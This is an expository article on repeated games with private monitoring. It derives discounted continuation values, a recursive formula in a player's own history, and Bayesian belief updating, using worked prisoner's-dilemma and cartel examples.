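# Discounted continuation payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring: the recursive formulation and the role of posterior beliefs

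## Repeated games in which players see different signals

A repeated game models a long-run relationship. The same players face the same choice in every period, and each can base her action on what she has learned about the past. Economists use repeated games to study collusion between firms, dealings between a company and its suppliers, informal insurance in developing countries and the credibility of governments. Repetition can sustain behavior that would not last in a single meeting, because a player who would otherwise cheat may hold back if her partner can retaliate later.

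A player can retaliate only if she finds out what her partner did. Much of the theory assumes that she does, or at least that everyone sees the same imperfect signal. Under private monitoring, which is harder to analyze, each player receives her own noisy signal of what the others did and never sees their signals. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traced the mathematical difficulty of these games to the players' lack of common information. His examples of such games include secret price cuts and trade in goods of uncertain quality.

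### The stage game and the weight on later periods

The one-period game that the players repeat is the stage game. It consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff u_i(a) to each player i for every action profile a, a profile being a list with one action per player. The best-known stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, write a player's payoffs with two parameters, g and l:

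| Own action | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (C) | 1 | −l |
| Defect (D) | 1+g | 0 |

Here g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. With g = l = 0.5, the four entries are 1, −0.5, 1.5 and 0. Because g equals l, defecting pays exactly 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two people who play once will both defect and get 0, though each would prefer the 1 from mutual cooperation. In the repeated game, a player's immediate gain from defecting doesn't depend on her beliefs, so they can affect her choice only through her expected future payoffs.

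The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff two periods away carries the weight δ², and so on. A player who receives u(1), u(2), u(3) and so forth has the discounted payoff

(1−δ) × [u(1) + δu(2) + δ²u(3) + …].

The factor 1−δ in front of the discounted sum only changes the units. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, explain this with an annuity. A payment of 1 in every period forever has a present value of 1/(1−δ), and multiplying by 1−δ gives 1. After the same multiplication, a single payment of 1 today is worth 1−δ. Payoffs in the repeated game are then on the same scale as those in the stage game, with 1 for permanent mutual cooperation and 0 for permanent mutual defection.

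Let δ = 0.5. The weights on successive periods are then 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so the current period carries half the total weight in a player's payoff. If a period is a month, that is very impatient. It is less odd if δ is read as the probability that the relationship continues after each period, another common interpretation, which *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) also discusses. The relationship then has an even chance of ending after each period.

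### Who sees what

At the end of a period in which the players chose the profile a, each player i receives a signal y_i. The list of signals y = (y_1, …, y_n) occurs with probability P(y|a). The possible signals and the function P make up the monitoring structure. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, written for a graduate course at MIT, sorts these structures into three types.

Under perfect monitoring, every player's signal is the action profile. Under public monitoring, the signal may be noisy, but all players see the same one. The usual example is Edward Green and Robert Porter's model of a cartel, in which firms choose their outputs and then observe the same market price, which depends on those outputs and on random demand. Private monitoring is the general case, in which player i sees only her own signal y_i, and the other players' signals may differ from hers.

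The everyday example of private monitoring is the secret price cut. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, asked how firms that have agreed on a high price can police the agreement. A firm can cheat without changing its posted price by quietly giving a discount to a particular buyer. Each firm observes its own sales and has to infer a rival's discount from the customers who leave, but customers also leave for ordinary reasons. Stigler used a rule of thumb under which a firm suspects a rival if the firm has lost more old customers than average, by at least one standard deviation, and the rival has gained more than its average share of them by the same margin. He put the chance of both happening when nobody has cut a price at about 10 per cent. An honest rival that came under suspicion this way would have no direct way of knowing it, because it cannot see the other firm's sales.

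*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) draws on European Commission decisions about 1990s cartels in lysine (an animal feed additive) and citric acid that faced this problem. Sellers typically agreed on prices with one industrial buyer at a time, so neither prices nor sales were public, whereas every firm observes the price in Green and Porter's model. The cartel members therefore reported their sales to each other every month, though generally nobody could verify the reports. An executive of Ajinomoto, which had the largest lysine quota, compiled the monthly scorecards, and the company hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors.

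*Lecture 8* from the same course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives other examples: an employer who judges a worker's output subjectively, and communities whose members see only the outcomes of their own dealings.

The prisoner's dilemma fits the price-cutting story without much forcing. In *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016), C means charging the collusive high price, D means a price cut, and each firm privately receives a good or a bad signal. Bhaskar and Obara call the two signals c and d, with c the more likely one when the other player has cooperated. Suppose that each player's signal is wrong with probability 0.1, whatever the two of them did, and that their errors are independent unless stated otherwise. Let ε be the probability that one given player errs while the other does not, and ξ the probability that both err. Then ε = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and ξ = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,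 and both signals are right with probability 1−2ε−ξ = 0.81. The full signal distribution P(y|a), with player 1's action and signal written first, is:

| Actions | (c, c) | (c, d) | (d, c) | (d, d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C, D | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| D, C | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D, D | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

In the second row, for instance, player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. The correct signals are d for player 1 and c for player 2, and that pair has probability 0.81.

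The symbols ε and ξ are kept separate because they can change while each player's own error rate, ε+ξ, stays at 0.1. With ε = ξ = 0.05, each player is still wrong one time in ten, but half of one player's errors now coincide with an error by the other. How much a player can infer about the other's signal from her own depends on how often their errors coincide.

The entries in the payoff table are averages. What a player actually receives in a period depends only on her own action and her own signal, so her income contains no information beyond the signal. Pai and colleagues and Wolitzky both give this standard interpretation. Without it, a player who collected 1.5 would know that the other had cooperated, because no other cell of the table contains that number, and the signal would be redundant. With an error rate of 0.1, a cooperator who receives 1.1875 after c and −0.6875 after d gets 1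 on average against a cooperator and −0.5 against a defector, as the table requires. For a defector, the amounts are 1.6875 after c and −0.1875 after d.

### Private histories and equilibrium

Player i's private history h_i is the list of her own past actions and signals. With two actions and two signals, each period adds one of four possible entries, so after ten periods there are 4¹⁰ possible private histories, a little over a million. A strategy assigns each history an action, or a probability for each action. Theorists often avoid private histories when they can. *Test-then-Punish* (2026), a statistical treatment of repeated games, lets players condition only on public histories because private ones would significantly complicate the analysis. This simplification is unavailable when the signals themselves are private.

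The other players' next actions depend on their private histories, which a player has to estimate from her own. Her estimate is the posterior belief μ_i, a probability distribution that she computes by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule is undefined after an event of probability zero, so most of the literature assumes full support, meaning that every signal a player might receive has positive probability after every action profile. The signal table above satisfies this assumption because none of its entries is zero. Pai and colleagues call the same condition "no observable deviations", which is perhaps more descriptive. Under full support, a player can never conclude with certainty from a signal that another player has departed from her strategy, because the same signal could have occurred by chance.

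The usual equilibrium concept is sequential equilibrium. It consists of strategies and beliefs such that, after every private history, each player's strategy from then on is a best reply to the others' strategies given her beliefs, and the beliefs are consistent with the strategies. Full support removes most of the problems that beliefs after unexpected events cause in other games. With perfect monitoring, one can use the simpler requirement that play form a Nash equilibrium (each strategy a best reply to the others) from every point onwards, because everybody knows which point the game has reached. With private signals nobody knows this, so players must rely on their beliefs about it.

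Folk theorems state that when players are patient enough, a repeated game has equilibria with almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on her. Such theorems hold for perfect monitoring and, when the signals are informative enough, for public monitoring. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2022) proves one for generic two-player games with private monitoring when the signals can take enough different values.

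These results concern δ close to 1, and the strategies behind them can depend on the exact value of δ. Cavounidis and colleagues looked for strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. They found that in the prisoner's dilemma with full support and independent errors, the only such equilibria have both players defecting in every period. The δ = 0.5 in the example is therefore best read as a value that both players know exactly, which is a strong assumption for two real firms.

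### Grim trigger

The simplest strategy that rewards cooperation is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the first d signal and then defects for ever. In the example with perfect monitoring, each player gets 1 if both use it. A player who defects gets 1.5 in that period and at most 0 in each later period, because her opponent then defects permanently, so her discounted payoff is at most 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. In general, cooperation is at least as good as defection if (1−δ)(1+g) ≤ 1, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1+g). With g = 0.5 the bound is one third, so δ = 0.5 satisfies it.

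If the players receive the private signals instead and both use grim trigger, both cooperate in period 1. With probability 0.81 both see c and continue to cooperate. With probability 0.01 both see d and switch to defection. With probability 0.18 one player sees d and starts to punish a partner who cooperated, while the partner sees c and continues to cooperate. A public signal could not produce this split, because both players would see the same false alarm. The probability that both are still cooperating falls over time, and after five periods it is 0.81⁵, or about 0.35.

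Suppose player 1 has the private history (C, c) after the first period. If player 2 also saw c, he will cooperate in period 2 and her prospects are good. If he saw d, he has already switched to defection, and she will lose 0.5 next period by cooperating. Her observations are consistent with both cases, and would still be after four more c signals. Her continuation payoff depends on his history, which she cannot see, so she has to estimate that payoff from her own history alone.

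## The value of continuing, from everyone's history and from one player's own

To estimate her continuation payoff, player 1 needs its value for each history player 2 may have, and a probability for each of those histories. Pai and colleagues define the discounted payoff from these two pieces. The function W_i gives player i's expected payoff from now on for every combination of private histories, and V_i averages W_i over the histories the other players may have, given player i's own.

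Both functions take every player's strategy as fixed. They measure the value of following a strategy, whether or not it is a good one, so a player comparing two strategies has to compute both functions for each.

### The value when all histories are in view

W_i(h) is player i's discounted expected payoff from the current period on when the private histories are h = (h_1, …, h_n), where h_j is player j's history. No player can compute it during play, because each sees only their own history. If the players were firms in a cartel, an investigator who had all their records and knew their strategies could compute it.

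Write σ_j(a_j | h_j) for the probability that player j takes action a_j after her history h_j. The players randomize independently of one another, so the profile a occurs with probability σ(a | h), the product of these numbers. Then

W_i(h) = (1−δ) Σ_a σ(a | h) u_i(a) + δ Σ_a Σ_y σ(a | h) P(y | a) W_i(h, a, y).

Here Σ_a sums over action profiles and Σ_y over signal profiles. The argument (h, a, y) stands for the histories one period later, after each player j has added only her own action a_j and signal y_j to her history.

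The first of the formula's three operations is to take the expectation over actions. Suppose that player 1 cooperates after her history and player 2 cooperates with probability 0.5 after his. Her expected payoff today is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

Signal probabilities depend on the actions, so each action profile needs its own average. For example, player 1 receives c with probability 0.9 if player 2 cooperates and 0.1 if he defects. The average for a profile is the sum of W_i over every set of histories that could come next, weighted by the probability of the signals that lead there. Averaging these sums over the action profiles gives the expected continuation value. Blending the two actions into a "half-cooperation" before computing signal probabilities would be a mistake, because P(y | a) is defined only for actions that players actually take.

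Discounting gives today's payoff the weight 1−δ and tomorrow's value the weight δ. These weights sum to one, so W_i is a weighted average of stage-game payoffs and stays within their range, which is −0.5 to 1.5 in the example.

Some versions of the formula put the payoff inside the average over signals. *Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2012) does this with the payoff a player receives after her own action and signal. The result is the same because these payoffs average to the entries of the payoff table.

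### Four values for the prisoner's dilemma

Bhaskar and Obara work with two strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger (σ_C) and permanent defection (σ_D), and write V_ab for the payoff of σ_a against σ_b. In the notation used here, these payoffs are values of W_i, since each takes both players' current positions as given. The symbols V_CC, V_DC, V_CD and V_DD are standard enough to keep.

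If each player starts with σ_C or σ_D, each is always either still cooperating or defecting for good. W_i therefore takes one of only four values along the path of play, even though the two players can have 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, pairs of private histories after ten periods.

If both players defect for good, they get 0 in every period, so V_DD = 0.

If player 1 follows σ_C against a player who always defects, she loses 0.5 now. With probability 0.9 she correctly receives d and stops cooperating, after which both get 0. With probability 0.1 she receives c by mistake and faces the same situation again:

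V_CD = 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × V_CD + 0.9 × 0), so V_CD = −0.25 / 0.95 = −0.263.

If instead she always defects against a player who follows σ_C, she gets 1.5 now. He receives d with probability 0.9 and defects from then on, and with probability 0.1 he misses her defection:

V_DC = 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 × V_DC + 0.9 × 0), so V_DC = 0.75 / 0.95 = 0.789.

When both follow σ_C, each gets 1 now, and the four signal pairs lead to the four different positions:

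V_CC = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.81 × V_CC + 0.09 × V_CD + 0.09 × V_DC + 0.01 × V_DD).

Putting in the other three values gives V_CC = 0.5237 / 0.595 = 0.880.

With perfect monitoring the same equations have simpler solutions, and the comparison shows what the noise does.

| Player 1's strategy, player 2's strategy | Private signals, 10% errors | Perfect monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| σ_C, σ_C | 0.880 | 1 |
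| σ_D, σ_C | 0.789 | 0.75 |
| σ_C, σ_D | −0.263 | −0.25 |
| σ_D, σ_D | 0 | 0 |

Errors lower the value of mutual cooperation, because either player may start punishing when no one has cheated. They raise the value of cheating, because the victim sometimes fails to notice and the cheater collects 1.5 again. Against a partner who is certainly following σ_C, the advantage of cooperating over defecting shrinks from 0.25 to 0.091 but remains positive. Bhaskar and Obara show that, in general, V_CC exceeds V_DC when δ is above g/(1+g) and errors are rare enough, while V_DD exceeds V_CD for any parameters.

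Iwasaki, Joe and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, solve the same linear equations for grim trigger in closed form. In Bhaskar and Obara's symbols, and with the factor 1−δ put back, the formula is

V_CC = (1−δ) × [1 + δε(1+g−l) / (1 − δ(ε+ξ))] / [1 − δ(1−2ε−ξ)].

V_CC depends on the payoffs only through 1+g−l, the sum of the two players' payoffs when one defects and the other cooperates. Iwasaki and colleagues use g = l = 1 and the running example uses g = l = 0.5, so the sum is 1 in both. The two games therefore have the same V_CC for the same signals and discount factor.

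In this formula, raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9, with everything else unchanged, lowers V_CC from 0.880 to 0.402, because more patient players put more weight on later periods, and by then one of them has probably had a false alarm. Iwasaki and colleagues report an example with more accurate signals. When δ = 0.9, both signals are right 90 per cent of the time and each kind of single error occurs 1 per cent of the time, grim trigger gives a total discounted payoff of about 5.31, compared with 10 under permanent cooperation.

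Correlation between the errors raises V_CC. If ε = ξ = 0.05, each player is still wrong one time in ten, so V_CD and V_DC don't change. But both signals are right with probability 0.85 instead of 0.81, so V_CC rises to 0.892.

### Averaging over what the others have seen

Player 1 knows which position she is in herself. She has to guess player 2's. Her continuation value is

V_i(h_i) = Σ_{h_−i} μ_i(h_−i | h_i) W_i(h_i, h_−i),

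where h_−i is the list of everybody else's private histories and μ_i(h_−i | h_i) is the posterior probability she gives to that list after seeing her own h_i. This is the second layer of Pai and colleagues' definition. Nothing new happens to the payoffs here. The formula is an ordinary weighted average of numbers that the first layer has already produced.

Return to player 1 after the history (C, c), with both players starting on σ_C. Both cooperated in period 1, and the errors are independent, so player 2 received c with probability 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. If she follows σ_C from here, her continuation value is

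V_1(C, c) = 0.9 × 0.880 + 0.1 × (−0.263) = 0.766.

After (C, d) her strategy is to defect for good. Player 2 still received c with probability 0.9, and she gets

V_1(C, d) = 0.9 × 0.789 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.711.

The 0.711 is what she gets by doing as σ_C prescribes, and some other continuation might be worth more.

In this game, player 1 needs to know only the probability μ that player 2 is still cooperating. Following σ_C is worth μ V_CC + (1−μ) V_CD and following σ_D is worth μ V_DC, both linear in μ. The same simplification works whenever the others' strategies have finitely many internal states. In *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, Mailath and Morris (2006) study private signals that are close to a common public one and show that a player can evaluate any continuation strategy using only her own current state and her beliefs about the others' states. Phelan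 and Skrzypacz compute the value recursively for each state the others might be in, then average these values using the player's beliefs as weights. The states and the rules for moving between them are enough to describe how people behave, but Mailath and Morris point out that checking whether the behavior is optimal also requires tracking how each player's beliefs change.

### A recursion in the player's own histories

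The definition so far detours through histories that player i never sees. One can also write a recursion that mentions only her own:

V_i(h_i) = (1−δ) E[u_i | h_i] + δ E[V_i(next own history) | h_i].

It follows from the two layers by the law of iterated expectations, the rule that today's forecast of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast.

Substitute the formula for W_i into the formula for V_i. The part about today becomes (1−δ) times the stage payoff, averaged over actions and over the others' histories, and that is (1−δ) E[u_i | h_i]. The part about tomorrow becomes

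δ Σ μ_i(h_−i | h_i) σ(a | h) P(y | a) W_i(h, a, y),

summed over the others' histories h_−i, the actions a and the signals y. The product of the first three factors is the joint probability, from player i's point of view, that the others have the history h_−i, that everybody now plays a, and that the signals come out as y.

Now sort the terms of this sum by what player i herself will add to her list, the pair (a_i, y_i). Let q(a_i, y_i | h_i) be the total probability of the terms in one such group. Dividing each joint probability in the group by q turns the group into a probability distribution over the others' next histories, given that player i's own next history is (h_i, a_i, y_i). Bayes' rule says that this distribution is her posterior belief next period. So the sum within the group is q times an average of W_i under next period's belief, and that average is V_i(h_i, a_i, y_i) by definition.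 Adding up the groups gives

V_i(h_i) = (1−δ) E[u_i | h_i] + δ Σ_{(a_i, y_i)} q(a_i, y_i | h_i) V_i(h_i, a_i, y_i).

The player's own probability of choosing a_i is a factor in both the joint probability and q, so it cancels in the division. Phelan and Skrzypacz make the related observation that a player's beliefs after a given history don't depend on her own strategy. Full support guarantees that the division is possible.

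The example confirms the recursion. Before the first period there is no history to be uncertain about, so V_1 equals V_CC = 0.880. In the first period player 1 gets 1 and receives c with probability 0.9. The recursion gives

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.766 + 0.1 × 0.711) = 0.880.

Suppose that in the second period she instead ignored the possibility of errors on player 2's side and was sure that he had received c. She would then value her position at 0.880 after (C, c) and at 0.789 after (C, d), and the right-hand side would come to 0.936. The same plan in the same game would be worth 0.880 according to the first layer and 0.936 according to the recursion. The extra 0.056 comes from continuation payoffs that she expects but will not, on average, receive.

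Player 1 can get the wrong continuation value even if her belief about player 2's signal is right on average. Suppose the errors are correlated, with ε = ξ = 0.05. Player 2 has received c with probability 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 if player 1 received c, and with probability 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 if she received d. Weighted by the probabilities of player 1's signals, 0.9 and 0.1, these average 0.9. With the correct posteriors, V_1(C, c) = 0.828 and V_1(C, d) = 0.395, and the recursion returns V_CC = 0.892. If player 1 used 0.9 after both signals, it would return 0.885, because she would miss that player 2 is more likely to cooperate when she does, and her payoff from cooperating depends on both of them cooperating at once.

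The recursion in player i's own histories still depends on the other players' histories, through her belief about them. She needs this belief to compute E[u_i | h_i], since her payoff today depends on the others' actions today, and to compute q, since those actions affect the signal she will get.

### One solution, and how fast one can approach it

W_i appears on both sides of its own definition, but for fixed strategies the equation has exactly one bounded solution.

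Take any bounded function F of the history profile as a guess for W_i, and put it into the right-hand side of the equation:

(TF)(h) = (1−δ) Σ_a σ(a | h) u_i(a) + δ Σ_a Σ_y σ(a | h) P(y | a) F(h, a, y).

Applying T to a guess F gives a new guess, TF. Suppose two guesses, F and G, differ by at most m everywhere. Today's payoffs are the same in TF and TG, so they cancel when we subtract one from the other, leaving δ times an average of differences between F and G. Each of those differences is at most m, so their average is too, and TF and TG differ by at most δm everywhere. T is therefore a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two guesses by a fixed factor below one, here δ.

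The bounded solution is unique. If W and W′ were both bounded solutions, applying T would leave both unchanged, so the largest gap m between them would satisfy m ≤ δm, which is possible only if m = 0. A solution exists because applying T repeatedly to any bounded starting guess makes the gaps between successive guesses shrink, each at most δ times the previous one, so the guesses converge to a bounded function that solves the equation. This is the Banach fixed-point theorem, and it applies even though there are infinitely many histories. The same method is common in dynamic programming. QuantEcon, a project that publishes open textbooks on quantitative economics, calls the corresponding operation a policy operator and interprets its unique fixed point as the lifetime value of following the policy.

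The word "bounded" is necessary because the equation also has unbounded solutions. If δ = 0.5, adding 2^t to W_i at every set of histories of length t also adds 0.5 × 2^(t+1) = 2^t to the right-hand side, so the equation still holds. But the value of two players following σ_C would then be 1.880 at the start of the game, even though the largest payoff in any period is 1.5. The added value is a payoff that is always postponed by another period and never received. Requiring bounded values excludes this solution.

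If we start all four values in the example at zero and repeatedly apply the right-hand sides of their equations, V_CC is 0.500, 0.725 and 0.817 after the first three rounds, 0.870 after five and 0.8800 after ten. The exact value is 0.8801. The result after T rounds is the discounted payoff from the first T periods alone, so its difference from the exact value is the payoff lost by ignoring later periods.

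The periods after the first T carry total weight δ^T, so replacing their average payoff with any number in the range of stage payoffs causes an error of at most δ^T times the width of that range. In the prisoner's dilemma, stage payoffs range from −0.5 to 1.5, a width of 2. With δ = 0.5, replacing the average payoff after ten periods with zero therefore causes an error of at most 2/1024, which is under 0.002. The bound holds for W_i at every pair of histories, so it also holds for V_i, which averages W_i over the others' histories. The actual error in V_CC is only about 0.0001, because cooperation has usually broken down long before the tenth period and the later payoffs are mostly zero.

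If the payoff sum is truncated, guaranteeing an error under 0.002 in this game takes 10 periods with δ = 0.5, 66 with δ = 0.9 and 688 with δ = 0.99. Even with ten periods, 4⁹ = 262,144 joint signal paths lead to the last period when both players use pure strategies. Truncation is therefore of little practical help when players are patient, unless histories can be grouped. The four equations avoid both truncation and listing the paths.

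### Where the order of the steps matters

Payoffs are bounded and the discount weights sum to one, so the sums converge in any arrangement, and averaging and discounting can be done in either order. V_DC, the payoff to a player who always defects against σ_C, is an example. Averaging within each period first, she expects 1.5 in the first period, 0.15 in the second, 0.015 in the third and so on, because she earns 1.5 only while her partner has missed every earlier defection. Discounting these amounts gives 0.75 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05² + …) = 0.789. We can also discount along each possible path first. If her partner first receives d at the end of period k, her discounted total is 1.5 × (1 − 0.5^k), and this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1^(k−1). Averaging over k again gives 0.789. Likewise, player i can use her belief about the others' private histories to average W_i directly, or to average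 each future period's expected payoff and then discount.

Choosing a strategy is different because a player can base her choice only on what she knows at the time. In the earlier example of correlated errors, with ε = ξ = 0.05, suppose both players have just cooperated in period 1 and the signals have not yet arrived. Player 1 is to choose between σ_C and σ_D from period 2 on, against a partner who follows σ_C.

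If she must choose before any signal arrives, σ_C is worth 0.777 to her and σ_D 0.711. If she chooses after seeing her own signal, she takes σ_C after c and σ_D after d, for an average of 0.9 × 0.828 + 0.1 × 0.395 = 0.785. If she could see player 2's signal before choosing, she would match his position and get 0.9 × 0.892 = 0.803. In the formula for the best continuation value, the maximum therefore goes inside the average over her own future signals and outside the average over the other player's histories. Finding the best reply to each possible h_−i first and then averaging with the posterior gives 0.803, which is too high because she never observes h_−i. Any error from this ordering is an overstatement, because the average of the best values is never smaller than the best average.

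Pai and colleagues follow this order in proving their result for private signals, which limits how far equilibrium play can depart from the stage game when no single player affects the signals much. They let a player deviate to the action that maximizes today's expected payoff under her posterior. She then continues as though she had played the action her strategy prescribed, recording that action in her history instead of the true one. The same function W_i therefore appears in both the value of deviating and the value of conforming. These values differ only in today's payoff and the signal probabilities, and the proof bounds the difference in those probabilities.

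In each period, the players are in effect playing a one-shot game in which each privately knows her own history. Amarante (2003), in *Recursive structure and equilibria in games with private monitoring*, represents the whole repeated game as a sequence of such static games with incomplete information, and argues on this basis that games with private monitoring have a recursive structure, contrary to what many had believed. But the static games grow over time, because every period adds to the private histories that a player might have, and after each history she needs a belief about the other players' histories.

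## Beliefs about what the others have seen

At the start of the game neither player has a history, so a player can be uncertain only about which strategy the other has picked. After each period she updates her belief using the action she has just taken and the signal she has just received. She can therefore compute her beliefs forward from the first period, unlike values, which she computes backward because today's value depends on the values that may follow it.

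### Bayes' rule for the others' histories

Suppose that player i has the history h_i and the belief μ_i(h_−i | h_i), and that she then plays a_i and receives y_i. In the same period the others play some a_−i and receive some y_−i, so their histories grow to (h_−i, a_−i, y_−i). Her new belief that they have these longer histories is

μ_i(h_−i, a_−i, y_−i | h_i, a_i, y_i) = μ_i(h_−i | h_i) σ_−i(a_−i | h_−i) P(y_i, y_−i | a_i, a_−i) / K,

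where K is the sum of the same product over every possible h_−i, a_−i and y_−i. The numerator multiplies her old belief by the probability that the others would play a_−i after that history, and by the probability of the signals given everybody's actions. K is the probability, from her point of view, of receiving y_i after playing a_i.

Under this rule, player i's posterior depends only on her history and the others' strategies, not on her own strategy, as in the notation of Pai and colleagues. This is because her action affects the signals that the others receive, but the plan behind it does not. If a firm charges a low price, its rival loses the same customers whether the firm chose that price deliberately, at random or by mistake. Two players with the same history of actions and signals therefore hold the same belief, even if one has followed her strategy and the other has departed from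 it.

The rule for updating a player's beliefs includes the others' strategies because those strategies determine what a signal is evidence of. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), which covers a broader class of games with a hidden state, explicitly assumes "strategy independence of beliefs". In a repeated game with private signals, a player's belief is independent of her own strategy but not of the others'.

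### Four formulas for the prisoner's dilemma

Kandori (2008) points out in *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that these inferences quickly become complicated even when strategies are relatively simple. Grim trigger is one of the manageable cases, because player 1 needs to track only μ, the probability that player 2 is still following σ_C. Bhaskar and Obara write χ_Cc(μ) for her new belief after she plays C and receives c, and define χ_Cd, χ_Dc and χ_Dd in the same way.

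| Her action and signal | New belief | With ε = 0.09, ξ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| C, c | μ(1−2ε−ξ) / [μ(1−ε−ξ) + (1−μ)(ε+ξ)] | 0.81μ / (0.1 + 0.8μ) |
| C, d | με / [μ(ε+ξ) + (1−μ)(1−ε−ξ)] | 0.09μ / (0.9 − 0.8μ) |
| D, c | με / [μ(1−ε−ξ) + (1−μ)(ε+ξ)] | 0.09μ / (0.1 + 0.8μ) |
| D, d | μξ / [μ(ε+ξ) + (1−μ)(1−ε−ξ)] | 0.01μ / (0.9 − 0.8μ) |

Each denominator is the probability of her signal. Each numerator is the joint probability that he was following σ_C, she received that signal and he received c. His signal must be c because σ_C continues only after c. The last two numerators are so small because he receives c only in error when she has defected.

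She updates her belief in two steps, first inferring from her signal whether he cooperated and then allowing for what he may have seen. At the belief μ = 0.74375, σ_C and σ_D are worth the same to her. If she holds this belief, cooperates and receives c, the probability that he cooperated rises to 0.9 × 0.74375 / 0.695 = 0.963. If he did cooperate, he received c with probability 0.9, so he is still following σ_C with probability 0.963 × 0.9 = 0.867. If she receives d instead, that probability is 0.09 × 0.74375 / 0.305 = 0.219.

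| Belief before the period | C, c | C, d | D, c | D, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8875 | 0.8875 | 0.420 | 0.099 | 0.047 |
| 0.74375 | 0.867 | 0.219 | 0.096 | 0.024 |

If she starts out certain that he is cooperating, her belief falls to 0.9 whether she sees c or d. She already knows what he did, so a d can only be an error in her own signal, and with independent errors it tells her nothing about whether his signal was wrong. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that he mistakenly saw d after she cooperated. After the history (C, d), her belief is 0.9 if she was certain that he began with σ_C, but 0.219 if she initially gave that a probability of three in four.

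In the example, a player's belief is 0.9 after either first-period signal, c or d. If she acts only on that belief, she cannot respond differently to the two signals, so she cannot punish a defection. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) cites a more general result by Hitoshi Matsushima for games with independent signals. If players use pure strategies that depend on history only through beliefs, the only equilibria repeat equilibria of the stage game.

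This coincidence disappears when the errors are correlated, because her own false alarm then makes his more likely. With ε = ξ = 0.05, if she starts out certain, her belief falls to 0.944 after c and to 0.5 after d, as in the earlier calculation of continuation values.

### The belief that good signals cannot push past

A long run of c signals doesn't make player 1 certain. Setting χ_Cc(μ) = μ and solving gives the fixed point

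θ = (1−3ε−2ξ) / (1−2ε−2ξ),

which is 0.71/0.8 = 0.8875 in the example. At this belief, a c raises the probability that he cooperated in the period just past from 0.8875 to 0.986. But he may have received a false d in that same period, and this one chance in ten brings the probability that he is still following σ_C back to 0.8875. The good news about his last action exactly offsets the new doubt about his last signal.

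Starting from 0.74375, her belief rises to 0.867, 0.885 and 0.887 after successive c signals, and it continues to rise towards 0.8875. Starting from certainty, it falls to 0.9, 0.889 and 0.888, so each c leaves her slightly less confident. The fixed point depends on the accuracy of the signals. It is 0.990 with independent errors of one per cent and 0.9375 with the correlated errors above.

Bhaskar and Obara assume that ε and ξ are both below 1/6, as they are in the example. The other three formulas then always lower the belief. Dividing each by μ leaves ε or ξ over a weighted average of ε+ξ and 1−ε−ξ, and that average is larger than the numerator. All four formulas are increasing in μ, so a player who starts below θ stays below it after every history. This ceiling matters because a player will keep cooperating only if c signals can keep her belief above 0.74375, the belief at which she is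 indifferent.

### After a player's own mistake

Under grim trigger, player 1 should defect once she has seen a d. Suppose her belief starts at 0.74375, falls to 0.219 when she receives d, and she then cooperates by accident. If she now receives c, the ordinary formula gives χ_Cc(0.219) = 0.645, and a second accident followed by another c raises her belief to 0.848. If she had defected as planned and received c, her belief would have been 0.072.

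The two cases differ because her accidental cooperation affected what player 2 saw. If he was still following σ_C, he probably saw c and went on cooperating, whereas her defection would probably have made him start defecting. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the action was a mistake, so a player who has strayed from her strategy can always compute her belief about player 2, provided that K isn't zero.

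Full support guarantees this, and it is enough that each player's own signals always have positive probability. Phelan and Skrzypacz assume that every combination of signals always has positive probability, a stronger condition that fails under public monitoring, where all players see the same signal.

Full support also means she never suspects player 2 of departing from his strategy. The rule weights his actions by σ_−i, so an action his strategy excludes gets probability zero, however many d signals she has seen. If both players are supposed to start with σ_C and he secretly defects in period 1, she will probably receive d but will still believe, with probability 0.9, that he is cooperating.

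### When a signal should have been impossible

Without full support, a player may receive a signal that has probability zero under the equilibrium strategies. Then K = 0, and Bayes' rule does not define a posterior. Sequential equilibrium handles this case by requiring beliefs to be consistent, a condition due to David Kreps and Robert Wilson. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) restates the condition for finite games. Equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of beliefs computed by Bayes' rule along a sequence of strategy profiles that converges to the equilibrium strategies, where every player takes every action with positive probability in each profile. In effect, each player attributes a zero-probability signal to very unlikely mistakes.

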